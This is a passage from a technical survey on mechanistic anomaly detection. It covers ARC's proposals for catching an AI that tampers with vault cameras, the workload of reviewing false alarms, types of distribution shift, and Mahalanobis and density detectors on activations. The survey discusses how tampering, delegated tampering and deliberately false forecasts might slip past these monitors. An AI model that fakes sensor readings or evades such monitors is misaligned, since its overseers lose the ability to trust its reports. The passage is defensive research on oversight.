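Matolcsi describes a further ARC proposal, which relies on tampering having to be complete to be convincing. The detector deletes some of the actions in a plan and uses the predictor to work out what the cameras would then show. If an honest plan loses the step that locks the door, the robber takes the diamond, but the cameras still agree because they all show an empty vault. If a tampering plan loses one of its steps, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. The detector therefore flags any plan that has a subset of actions that would produce contradictory camera footage. This test doesn't depend on how unusual the defence is, so the nanobot swarm could pass.

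The table shows what two cameras would record with a robber in the vault and only part of each plan carried out.

| Full plan | Part carried out | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | Nothing | Empty | Empty |
| Fake both cameras' images | Fake camera 1's image | Diamond | Empty |
| Lock the door and protect both cameras from a robber who fakes images | Protect camera 1 | Empty | Diamond |

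The last row is one of Matolcsi's objections. The robber plans to steal the diamond and cover up the theft, so an honest system defends the diamond and the cameras. Without the lock and the protection for camera 2, the robber would take the diamond and fake camera 2's image, while camera 1 would correctly show an empty vault. The detector would flag the plan, although the plan would have kept the diamond in the vault and the images genuine. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

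Matolcsi also points out that a system can delegate tampering. A single step in its plan might be to hire people to fake all the images. With that step, both cameras show a diamond, and without it, both show an empty vault. Hiring honest guards would produce the same pattern. As he understands it, ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation, such as the fact that the hired people will fake camera 1's image, instead of parts of the plan. But the explanation of an honest defence includes facts like the constancy of gravity, and he had no idea whether the predicted images would still agree if that fact were deleted. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal.

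The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post on distinguishing mechanisms argues against giving up on a method because an AI could delegate tampering to an outside agent. That agent would still have to tamper deliberately at some point, and developers can closely supervise the AI's actions for signs that it is creating or recruiting such agents. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher agreed that an aligned AI might fail to align the AI systems it builds, and said that ARC's agenda offers no guarantee against this.

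A plan with n steps has 2ⁿ subsets of steps, which is more than a trillion for 40 steps, but Matolcsi thinks an efficient search could probably handle that many. He is more worried that nobody knows a principled way to delete parts of a plan, or of the reasons it works. Developers could delete pieces at random, or add noise to the model's activations, and look for contradictions in the predictions. He considers such experiments very promising but does not see how they depend on ARC's theory of explanations.

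### The cost of reviewing every alarm

Developers could also accept the false alarms and investigate each one. Xu describes a process in which they list the mechanisms that occurred on the trusted data and flag any others. When a flagged mechanism turns out to be harmless, they add it to the list.

The workload depends heavily on how rare real anomalies are. Suppose a system runs 1,000,000 episodes, of which 10 are anomalous, and its detector catches 90% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 1%. Then

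true alarms = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 830 hours finding nine anomalies and would never see the tenth. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, developers would need to run the detector on about 330,000 trusted examples that weren't used to build it and get no false alarms.

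A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged episodes. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, this would leave about 100 false alarms and eight real ones. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless new kind of defence would be new to both detectors. Xu's list would save more work if many alarms came from the same few mechanisms, because reviewers could clear each mechanism once. But the detector would have to recognise the same mechanism in different episodes, and an overly broad entry might also cover tampering.

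The 1% rate also holds only if normal work stays as it was when the developers set the threshold. Trusted data are often easier than the work that follows, because people can check easy cases more reliably. Johnston and colleagues included a shift from easy to hard examples in their tests on language models. Suppose the scores on easy trusted data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. If harder work raises the average normal score by 1 without changing the spread, 9.2% of normal episodes exceed the threshold, and the 10,000 false alarms become about 92,000. If the average rises by 2, 37% exceed it.

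Raising the threshold to 3.33 would bring the false-alarm rate back to 1% after the smaller shift. But if the anomalies' scores have the same spread and do not rise with the normal ones, the detector would then catch only 61% of anomalies instead of 90%. To choose the new threshold, the developers would also need hard examples they knew to be normal, and they may have used easy ones in the first place because hard ones were scarce.

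Even with unlimited time, a reviewer would need evidence independent of the video, such as from opening the vault. ARC accepts that people may be unable to judge some flagged cases properly, and that in others even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

Flagging everything new is therefore most practical when a false alarm does little harm. A developer who discards suspicious training examples loses some data, though the discarded examples may be mostly unusual cases that the model needed to learn from. A planner can reject an unfamiliar plan if a familiar one will also work. ARC argues that a system restricted this way could still do better than people, because it could carry out plans that nobody understands as long as the sensor readings came about in the normal way. For catching an AI that turns on its developers, ARC thinks it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation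 and supervise it more closely. Xu adds that this approach suits a world that does not change too fast, where the AI does not need to take new actions that people cannot understand.

Raising an alarm at every new situation does not suit a system that has to protect a diamond from new kinds of robbery, and ARC considers it absolutely necessary for a solution to ELK to work in new situations. Xu's standard example is a meteor on course to kill everyone. An AI might respond with an unprecedented plan to deflect it, or it might rebel while people are distracted. If the detector blocks both plans and people cannot review them in time, the meteor hits.

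## Which kinds of distribution shift change a model's internal mechanism?

Data can change in several ways after training, but only some affect how a model computes its answers. New lighting may alter every image without altering the reasons for the model's answers. The correct answers may also change while the images and the model's computation stay the same.

### Four kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

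p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Later data follow p′(x, y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factors change:

- **Covariate shift:** p′(x) ≠ p(x), but p′(y | x) = p(y | x). The inputs change, while any given input keeps its old label.
- **Label shift:** p′(y) ≠ p(y), but p′(x | y) = p(x | y). Some classes become more common, and each class looks as it did before.
- **Concept shift:** p′(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). The same input now tends to have a different label. The shift is pure if p′(x) = p(x).
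- **Semantic shift:** p′(y) > 0 for some class that had p(y) = 0. A new class appears.

The terminology varies. Yang and colleagues' survey calls the appearance of new classes "semantic (label) shift", while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls it "concept/semantic shift". The kinds also overlap, since a change in how common the classes are usually changes p(x) and p(y | x) too. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes. For example, a driving system may encounter its first bicycle in daylight (semantic shift), a familiar car at night (covariate shift), or its first bicycle at night (both).

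### One classifier under each shift

Suppose a hand-built model judges from a photograph whether an apple is ripe. It measures the apple's average red value R and green value G, computes r = R/(R + G), and answers "ripe apple" if r is above 0.6 and "unripe apple" otherwise. The training photographs were all bright, with R + G above 200. The model also contains a rule that never ran on those photographs. When R + G is below 100, the model ignores colour and answers "ripe apple" if the apple is large.

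A ripe apple has R = 180 and G = 60, so r = 0.75. If the lamp dims to half its brightness, R = 90 and G = 30. The photograph looks different, but r is still 0.75 and the model gives the right answer by the usual rule. At a quarter of the original brightness, R + G is only 60, and the model switches to using size. It still answers correctly if the apple is large, so a correct answer under covariate shift does not show that the mechanism stayed the same.

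Suppose that late in the season the share of ripe apples rises from 50% to 90%. The model processes each photograph as before, but the best answer for some borderline apples changes. If a colour is three times as common among unripe apples as among ripe ones, an apple of that colour used to have a 25% chance of being ripe. It now has a 75% chance (odds of 9 × ⅓ = 3 to 1), but the model still answers "unripe apple".

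A tomato with R = 200 and G = 50 has r = 0.8, so the model calls it a ripe apple. The tomato's shape is new, but the model doesn't use shape. The orchard may also switch to a variety that turns red a month before it ripens. If the distribution of photographs stays the same, the model's computation doesn't change, but its answers are now often wrong.

| Shift | Example | Does the input look new? | Does the model use a different mechanism? | Is the answer still right? |
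|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Lamp at half brightness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covariate | Lamp at a quarter of its brightness | Yes | Yes, it uses size | Only if size agrees with ripeness |
| Label | More of the apples are ripe | No, though the mix of colours changes | No | Usually, except for borderline apples |
| Semantic | Tomatoes arrive | Yes, in shape | No | No |
| Concept | A variety reddens before it ripens | No | No | Often not |

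These answers depend on the model, since a network that had learned to use shape might process the tomato in a way it never processed an apple. The answers also depend on the data used to describe the mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. For example, "it judges by colour" fully explains the apple model only for well-lit photographs.

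### Whether detectors should flag new conditions

According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, detecting covariate shift is controversial because models are generally supposed to cope with it. But the survey also offers a broader definition of OOD that includes more than new classes and covers any input to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under this definition, a medical classifier might reject any scan that differs from its training data, even if the disease is familiar. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise argues that detectors should catch covariate shift because it can make a network's outputs unreliable.

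*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) presents benchmarks in which a detector must reject new classes but accept familiar classes in new conditions. One benchmark used a network trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The normal test images also included digits from two other sources, one of them photographs of house numbers, and the anomalies included images of letters. A detector that used the network's top probability separated letters from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.888. When the normal images included the other digits, the AUROC fell to 0.325, so the detector tended to rank unfamiliar-looking digits as more anomalous than letters.

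The older form of the test had hidden this weakness. A score based only on the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer outputs, which mostly reflect image style, reached 0.998 on it. The researchers therefore proposed a score that removes the contribution of style. If content features x_s and style features x_n are independent, then p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n), and

log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n).

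This score reached 0.967 on letters in the harder test. On chest X-rays, with images from other hospitals counted as normal, it reached 0.995 for CT scans but only 0.525 for CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. Ignoring style evidently makes anomalies harder to detect when style is what distinguishes them from normal images.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark suite, includes full-spectrum tests, in which a detector should accept a blurry photo of a dog because it still shows a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that current detectors cannot reject most images of new classes without also rejecting many images in altered conditions that the model classifies correctly. These benchmarks grade detectors by what an image shows, whereas MAD needs a standard based on how the model reaches its answer. If a classifier recognises a dog by its face in a sharp photo but by the grass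 behind it in a blurry one, a mechanistic detector should flag the blurry photo.

### What happens inside the network

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested whether language models process rare and common words differently in the same task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must continue with D. Changing how common the tokens are changes p(x), but the copying rule stays the same. The researchers searched five models for circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce most of the behaviour on their own.

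Much of the apparent difference between the 75 extracted circuits came from the search method, since repeated searches within one token-frequency band also produced different circuits. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and different bands gave different connections. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others, and activations from one band could replace those from another. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

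To check their tests, Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. The same tests found the difference in six models where the two rules demonstrably relied on different components. The negative result on token frequency is therefore informative, though they did not look for differences among features within a component. That result also means that a detector that compares circuit diagrams could raise an alarm when the underlying computation has not changed.

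Image classifiers give similar evidence. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeated a circuit search on many random subsets of a class's images and kept only the components it consistently selected. They then searched again on images of the same classes in unusual or degraded conditions. The new circuits overlapped more with the original ones than they did when both came from an ordinary search. The exception was ImageNet-O, which contains objects from outside the training classes and where the overlap varied widely. Anani and colleagues take this to suggest that new classes reconfigure the circuits for some classes but not others.

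They also report that circuits found on ordinary images reached 94% accuracy on a set of difficult photographs, compared with 7% for the whole network. This is weaker evidence of a stable mechanism than it seems, because they tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit biased towards that class could score well without recognising much.

Activations can change a lot under covariate shift. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to images of both known and new classes. On ImageNet, detectors that relied on statistics from the training data fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. Images of known and new classes were still easy to separate along the line between the two groups' average activations, as long as those averages came from the corrupted images. The affected layers depended on the corruption.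 Gaussian noise made the groups harder to separate in late layers, while defocus blur did so in early layers.

Lee and colleagues' detector follows this line as conditions change. It first guesses which images are new from the network's top probability, then averages the activations of each group and updates both averages with every batch. It improved AUROC on corrupted ImageNet images by at least 9 percentage points over earlier methods. However, the main tests had equal numbers of known and new images in each batch, and a monitor looking for a rare failure would have few anomalies from which to estimate the new group's average.

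The same movement can affect interpretability tools. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that describe activations as combinations of learned directions. A shift such as a change of language rotates the set of directions that the model mainly uses, so a dictionary learned on the old data fits less well. In the simplest case, where all activations lie along one line and that line turns by 30°, the old direction misses sin² 30° = 25% of their squared length. The weights have not changed, and the algorithm may not have either. Similarly, in the apple model, R and G halve when the light does, but the rule that uses their ratio stays the same.

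### New classes and old features

New classes can be hard to detect because networks do not always process them differently from known ones. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) describes a classifier that recognised 54 kinds of freshwater insects with about 90% accuracy, but the United States has some 1,200 species. At the threshold where it mistook new kinds for known ones as often as the reverse, it made these errors about 20% of the time, which made it unusable. In another example, a network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Activations for many images from the other four classes stayed near the centre of the activation space, away from the known classes, but others fell among the known classes.

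Li and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between dogs and cats, and argue that it is a flaw in the whole approach. To measure the problem, they trained a linear classifier on the last-layer activations of both known and new images, which gave it information that no real detector has. The classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet from the similar but new classes in the ImageNet-OOD dataset. Even with a very large vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

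They call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses these features. But the experiment shows only what a linear classifier can do with the last layer. A non-linear detector, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

Choosing which features to use was also difficult. A distance-based detector improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when the researchers kept only the feature directions that worked best for detecting a particular new dataset. But directions chosen for one dataset worked poorly on others, and nobody knows in advance which anomalies will appear.

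Detectors based on uncertainty had different problems. Ordinary ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, so a model may be unsure how to label a familiar image. These detectors separated such images from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which the models classified as confidently as known classes. Training the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outliers improved detection on most of the new-class benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in new conditions.

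Li and colleagues also object to using p(x) directly, because a point with low density under p(x) isn't necessarily more likely under another distribution. In their example, normal data come from a bell curve with mean 0 and new data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A value of −2 has a low density under the normal data but an even lower density under the new data. Ranking points by the exact density of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Ranking them by the ratio p(x | new)/p(x) gives 0.921, but this requires knowing something about the new data.

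If a network processes a dog as a cat, a mechanistic detector may be right not to flag the input, so catching such mistakes requires a separate check of whether the model's categories suit the input. However, overlapping activations in the last layer do not prove that the mechanism is the same, because different computations in earlier layers can produce the same final features.

### When the truth changes but the observations do not

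Let a(x) be all the activations that a fixed model f computes for an input x. Under pure concept shift, p′(x) = p(x), so the triple (x, a(x), f(x)) has the same distribution before and after the shift. Any anomaly score computed from the triple also has the same distribution, so any detector that uses such a score has an AUROC of 0.5. The orchard would need other information, which it could get by cutting some apples open, for example.

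Measurement tampering can be a concept shift for the person overseeing a system. In the vault example, the overseer sees a video o and wants to know y, whether the diamond is safe. Suppose 1 in 1,000 reassuring videos used to hide a theft, and a new planner raises this to 1 in 5. Then p(y = safe | o) falls from 0.999 to 0.8 for videos that look the same as before. If the fakes are imperfect, p(o) changes as well. If the trusted data already contained tampering at the same rate, there is no shift, because the risk was already there and the overseer hadn't noticed it.

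The predictor's input is instead the planned actions x, which differ between a plan to tamper with the camera and a plan to lock the door. The distribution of plans has changed, but the chance that the diamond survives a given plan has not. The shift is therefore a covariate shift for the predictor, although it is a concept shift for the overseer. The predictor's activations can differ between the two plans even when the predicted videos are identical.

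A toy problem from ARC shows why it matters which model is monitored. One program turns a string of 10,000 bits into an image by drawing lines, squares and other shapes, and a second model reports whether there is a square in the middle. When there is, the program has usually drawn a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. If the pixels are identical, so are the second model's activations. ARC's task is to tell the cases apart using the activations of both parts, because the first part still carries information about how the square arose. Likewise, a monitor attached to a model that receives only the vault's camera image could not distinguish cases that produce the same image.

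"Mechanism" can mean a process in the world or the computation inside a model. Dietterich's definition of an anomaly, a data point generated by a different process from the one that generates normal data, concerns the world. Causal models also use "mechanism" in this sense, for how one quantity in the world depends on others. A new variety of apple changes the process that makes apples red but not the sorting model's computation. A model's computation can also change without any change in the world's processes. ARC describes a video predictor that forecasts accurately during training only because this serves a goal of its own, and later gives deliberately false forecasts. The cameras and the vault could work exactly as before while the model used a new mechanism.

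## What can density models and Mahalanobis distance on activations detect?

When a model uses a new mechanism, some of its activations will probably take values, or combinations of values, that were rare on the trusted data. A simple detector fits a probability distribution to the trusted activations and flags inputs whose activations have low density under it. The distribution is usually a multivariate Gaussian, which is a bell curve in many dimensions. The anomaly score is then the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the trusted mean relative to how much the trusted data vary in that direction.

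### Fitting and scoring

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the layers and, within each layer, the positions. A language model computes a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of one), so the builder might use the last token of the prompt or average over all tokens. Averaging can dilute a signal that appears at only one token.
2. Run the model on the trusted inputs and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations at each layer. The matrix holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair.
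3. Regularise Σ if there are too few examples to estimate it well.
4. For a new input with activations z, compute the squared distance at each layer.
5. Combine the layers' scores, for example by averaging them.
6. Set a threshold using trusted examples that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

The squared distance is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

and the log-density of a Gaussian with d dimensions is

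log p(z) = −½ D²(z) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π.

Only the first term depends on z, so at a single layer, ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by density.

A layer with 1,024 activations has a covariance matrix Σ with 524,800 distinct entries. If the trusted examples do not outnumber the dimensions, Σ has no inverse, because the examples do not vary in some directions. The builder can add a small constant to every variance, keep only the directions in which the data vary most, or ignore the correlations. Johnston and colleagues tried several such variants on language models, including a detector that kept only the directions in which the trusted data varied. Restricting the detector to those directions makes the calculation possible, but it discards any activity in the other directions, where a new mechanism might be easiest to notice.

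Setting the threshold requires fresh examples because Mahalanobis distances are smaller for the examples used to fit the Gaussian than for new normal ones. With 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 Gaussian examples, the average squared distance is about 1,000 for the examples used in the fit but about 2,000 for new normal ones. A threshold based on the fitted examples would flag nearly every new input.

### Two activations with a known relation

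Suppose a video predictor has one activation for "diamond present" and another for "camera shows diamond". On the trusted data, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95 because the camera normally shows what is there. For a point (a, b),

D² = (a² − 2 × 0.95ab + b²) / (1 − 0.95²).

The point (4, 4) is extreme but fits the relation, as an unusually bright diamond might. Its squared distance is 16.4. The points (0.7, −0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7) are ordinary in each coordinate but break the relation, and each has a squared distance of 19.6. At (−0.7, 0.7), the camera shows a diamond that isn't there. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a threshold of 9.2 and flag all three points.

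The squared distance can be split into the first coordinate's share and the residual of the second coordinate given the first:

D² = a² + (b − 0.95a)² / (1 − 0.95²).

For (4, 4) this gives 16 + 0.4, and for (0.7, −0.7) it gives 0.5 + 19.1. The total treats both points as anomalies, while the residual alone flags only the broken relation. Some common ways of simplifying the covariance have the opposite effect:

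| Score | (4, 4) | (0.7, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared distance | 16.4 | 19.6 |
| Residual of the second coordinate | 0.4 | 19.1 |
| Distance with the correlation ignored | 32 | 1.0 |
| Distance along the direction of greatest variance only | 16.4 | 0 |
| Distance with 0.5 added to each variance | 13.1 | 1.8 |

On the trusted data, the sum of the two activations varies a lot but their difference varies very little, so a broken relation shows up in the direction of least variance. Regularisation gives such directions less weight because the data determine them poorly.

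In a real network, nobody labels the activations or says which relations matter. A layer with 1,000 activations has about 500,000 pairs, and many of their correlations are incidental. A harmless change that breaks one of these correlations, such as a new guard, could produce as large a residual as a faked image. Tampering could also leave the relation intact if it misled the predictor about the diamond as well as the camera. Keenan and colleagues observe that detectors of this kind all depend on an unusual mechanism leaving a detectable pattern in the activations. They cite work showing that attackers can craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while the activations look normal.

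### Distances to classes and to a background

A classifier's activations usually form a cluster for each class, and a single Gaussian fitted to all of them also covers the gaps between clusters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class c its own mean μ_c but used one covariance matrix for all classes. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

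D²_min(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Lee and colleagues base their argument for the Gaussian on the classifier's last layer. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for all classes and cancels when one compares them. The log-odds between two classes are then a linear function of z, as in an ordinary neural classifier. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the activations "might" be Gaussian. Their caution is justified because the term that cancels is the one that grows as a point moves far from every class, so a classifier can be accurate whatever the distribution looks like in that region.

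They tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the anomalies. The network's top probability gave an AUROC of 0.899, and the distance at the last layer gave 0.939. A weighted sum of distances from all layers raised this to 0.984, and also altering each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class raised it to 0.991. For several other kinds of anomaly, early layers alone did better than the last layer, but early layers also respond to harmless changes of style.

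Lee and colleagues learned the layer weights from validation examples. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the weighted sum because choosing the best weights requires known OOD data, which can bias the detector towards that data. Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune their settings using only normal training examples without losing performance.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied new classes that resemble the old ones. They rewrote the squared distance as a sum over the principal directions of the covariance matrix,

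D² = Σⱼ lⱼ² / λⱼ,

where lⱼ is the offset from the mean along direction j and λⱼ is the variance in that direction. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 stood out along the 120 directions with the greatest variance. Along the remaining directions they looked much like normal images, but there were so many of these directions that their sum swamped the useful part of the score.

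The proposed fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the squared distance D²₀ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

RMD_c(z) = D²_c(z) − D²₀(z).

The score is again the minimum over classes. The two Gaussians are nearly the same in directions where the classes don't differ, so their contributions cancel there. In a simulation where the new data differed from the old in only one of many dimensions, the ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 1 for the relative distance. The table gives AUROCs for some of the real tests.

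| Normal and new data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Known and new bacterial DNA | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| User requests with known and new purposes | Pre-trained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| User requests with known and new purposes | Fine-tuned on the known purposes | 0.979 | 0.976 |

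After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance did about as well on most of the tests, perhaps because fine-tuning removed features that did not help distinguish the classes. DNA was an exception. While the DNA classifier trained from scratch, the ordinary distance's AUROC rose to 0.66 and then fell to 0.53, even though the classifier's test accuracy kept improving. Improving a model's accuracy therefore does not always make its activations more suitable for this detector.

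Subtracting the background distance can also remove evidence of an unusual mechanism. Suppose the trusted data contain several classes of scene, and the camera shows what is there in all of them. If the camera then fails to match the diamond, both distances rise by 19.6 and the relative distance doesn't change. With only one class, the relative distance is zero for every input. In preliminary experiments on language models, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified relative distance did worse than the ordinary distance.

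### When activations are not Gaussian

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance works much better on some image classifiers than on others that are equally accurate. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced this to the lengths of the activation vectors. In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors have nearly constant length. With 1,024 independent activations of variance 1, the length is usually within about 1.5 of 32. In the classifiers where the distance did badly, lengths varied far more than they would for Gaussian vectors, both within classes and between them. Longer vectors got higher anomaly scores, whether or not the image was out of distribution. Plain images, such as a single block of colour, often passed as normal because they produce small activations.

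The remedy is to divide each vector by its length before fitting and scoring:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖.

Müller and Hein tested the change using five sets of foreign images and 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They set each threshold to accept 95% of normal images and measured the share of foreign images that the detector also accepted. The change lowered this share from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, and from 58.2% to 31.3% for one classifier and one dataset. They also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images on each classifier. The ordinary distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests on three classifiers, but failed none on those classifiers after the change.

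Three of the 44 classifiers did not improve. Two of them had been trained in a way that already kept their vectors fairly constant in length, and for one of those two, the share of foreign images accepted rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. So the change helps when lengths vary for reasons unrelated to what the detector is meant to detect, but otherwise it can discard useful information.

In the diamond example, scaling each point to length 1 keeps its direction but discards its distance from zero. After the covariance is refitted to the scaled trusted data, (4, 4) has a squared distance of 1.2, while (0.7, −0.7) has 7.2, the highest possible score. But (0.01, −0.01) also gets 7.2, although it may just be noise around zero. The method would also miss a mechanism that increased all the activations by the same factor.

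### Normalizing flows

A Gaussian can represent only linear relations between activations. A normalizing flow can represent curved ones. It is a neural network f that transforms data reversibly into a simple distribution p₀, usually a standard Gaussian. Its log-density is

log p(z) = log p₀(f(z)) + log |det ∂f/∂z|.

The second term, called the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around z. Many flows use coupling layers to keep this term easy to compute. A coupling layer leaves half its inputs unchanged, and scales and shifts the other half by amounts that a network computes from the unchanged half. Stacking these layers and changing which half stays fixed lets the flow fit complicated distributions.

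The split of the diamond example is a coupling layer with a linear shift. It keeps a and replaces b with

(b − 0.95a) / √(1 − 0.95²).

This turns (4, 4) into (4, 0.6) and (0.7, −0.7) into (0.7, −4.4). On the trusted data, the two new coordinates are independent with variance 1, so the squared length of the transformed point equals the Mahalanobis score. If the camera activation depended on the square of the diamond activation, a flow could learn that shift, but a Gaussian could not.

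More flexible models have not clearly done better than Gaussians on activations. Ren and colleagues fitted a flow to the CIFAR-100 network's activations, and its density gave an AUROC of 0.761 for CIFAR-10 images, slightly above the Gaussian's 0.749. After they subtracted a background score, the flow reached 0.783 and the Gaussian 0.810. On one of Johnston and colleagues' language models, a flow's density averaged 0.58. The Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs, which leaves out the density's volume term, averaged 0.74, about the same as on the raw activations.

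### Why high density need not mean normal

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption that a density model trained on normal images would give foreign images a low density. They trained Glow, a flow model, on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on SVHN's house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image on average.

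The same happened when a model trained on images of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, and when one trained on faces was tested on house numbers. Two other types of generative model also had the problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help. The effect ran in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a uniform colour had the highest likelihood of any tested.

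Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around that average. In a simple Gaussian example, normal data have 1,000 independent activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data have the same mean but a variance of 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is 1,000 for the normal data and 250 for the foreign data, so a detector that flags large distances ranks nearly every foreign input as more normal than nearly every normal one. Müller and Hein's plain images passed as normal for a similar reason.

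The volume term seemed at first to be the cause. The part of Glow's likelihood that came from p₀ was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would hope, but the volume term was higher by more than that difference. However, house numbers still had the higher likelihood in a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image.

Better density models might fix some of these failures, but *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) identifies a problem that remains even when the density is exact. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. For example, if the widths of some squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every width has the same density. If we record areas instead, a square with area A has density 1/(2√A), so a square of width 0.1 has nine times the density of one with width 0.9. The squares are the same, and either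 measurement can be computed from the other.

In general, if an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the new density at f(x) is

p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable f can give the points almost any ranking. In two or more dimensions, f can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that whether an event is anomalous should not depend on how someone chose to record it.

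Linear changes of coordinates do not affect Mahalanobis distance. For example, multiplying an activation by ten increases its variance a hundredfold but leaves the distance the same. Non-linear changes do affect it, and the layers of a neural network apply such changes one after another. Two layers can therefore rank the same inputs differently even if no information is lost between them. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely choose features to defeat a density method, so their constructions show how such methods can fail but don't measure how often they do. They also argue that learning better features does not remove the problem, because it can persist even if the features contain only relevant information.

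### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

One response is to treat unusually high densities as suspicious too. In high dimensions, the point with the greatest density can be very unlike a typical sample. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions is densest at its mean, but nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore check whether the log-density of new inputs is close to its usual value. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

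|(1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p(x) on the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from normal validation data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. It failed when normal and foreign data had similar likelihoods. A different generative model, trained on images of clothing, assigned about the same likelihoods to images of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. Batch testing is also poorly suited to rare failures, because one faked video among nine genuine ones shifts the batch average only a tenth as much as ten fakes would.

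A typicality test uses only the density, even for single inputs, so it cannot distinguish two points with the same density. In the diamond example, (4.37, 4.37) and (0.7, −0.7) have the same squared Mahalanobis distance, although only the first keeps the relation. Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates.

A likelihood ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. It divides the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution, and a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. For the diamond example, one could choose a background in which the two activations have their usual variances but no correlation. Subtracting the squared Mahalanobis distance under this background from the original squared distance gives 16.4 − 32 = −15.6 for (4, 4) and 19.6 − 1.0 = 18.6 for (0.7, −0.7), so only the point that breaks the usual relation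 between the activations now has a high anomaly score.

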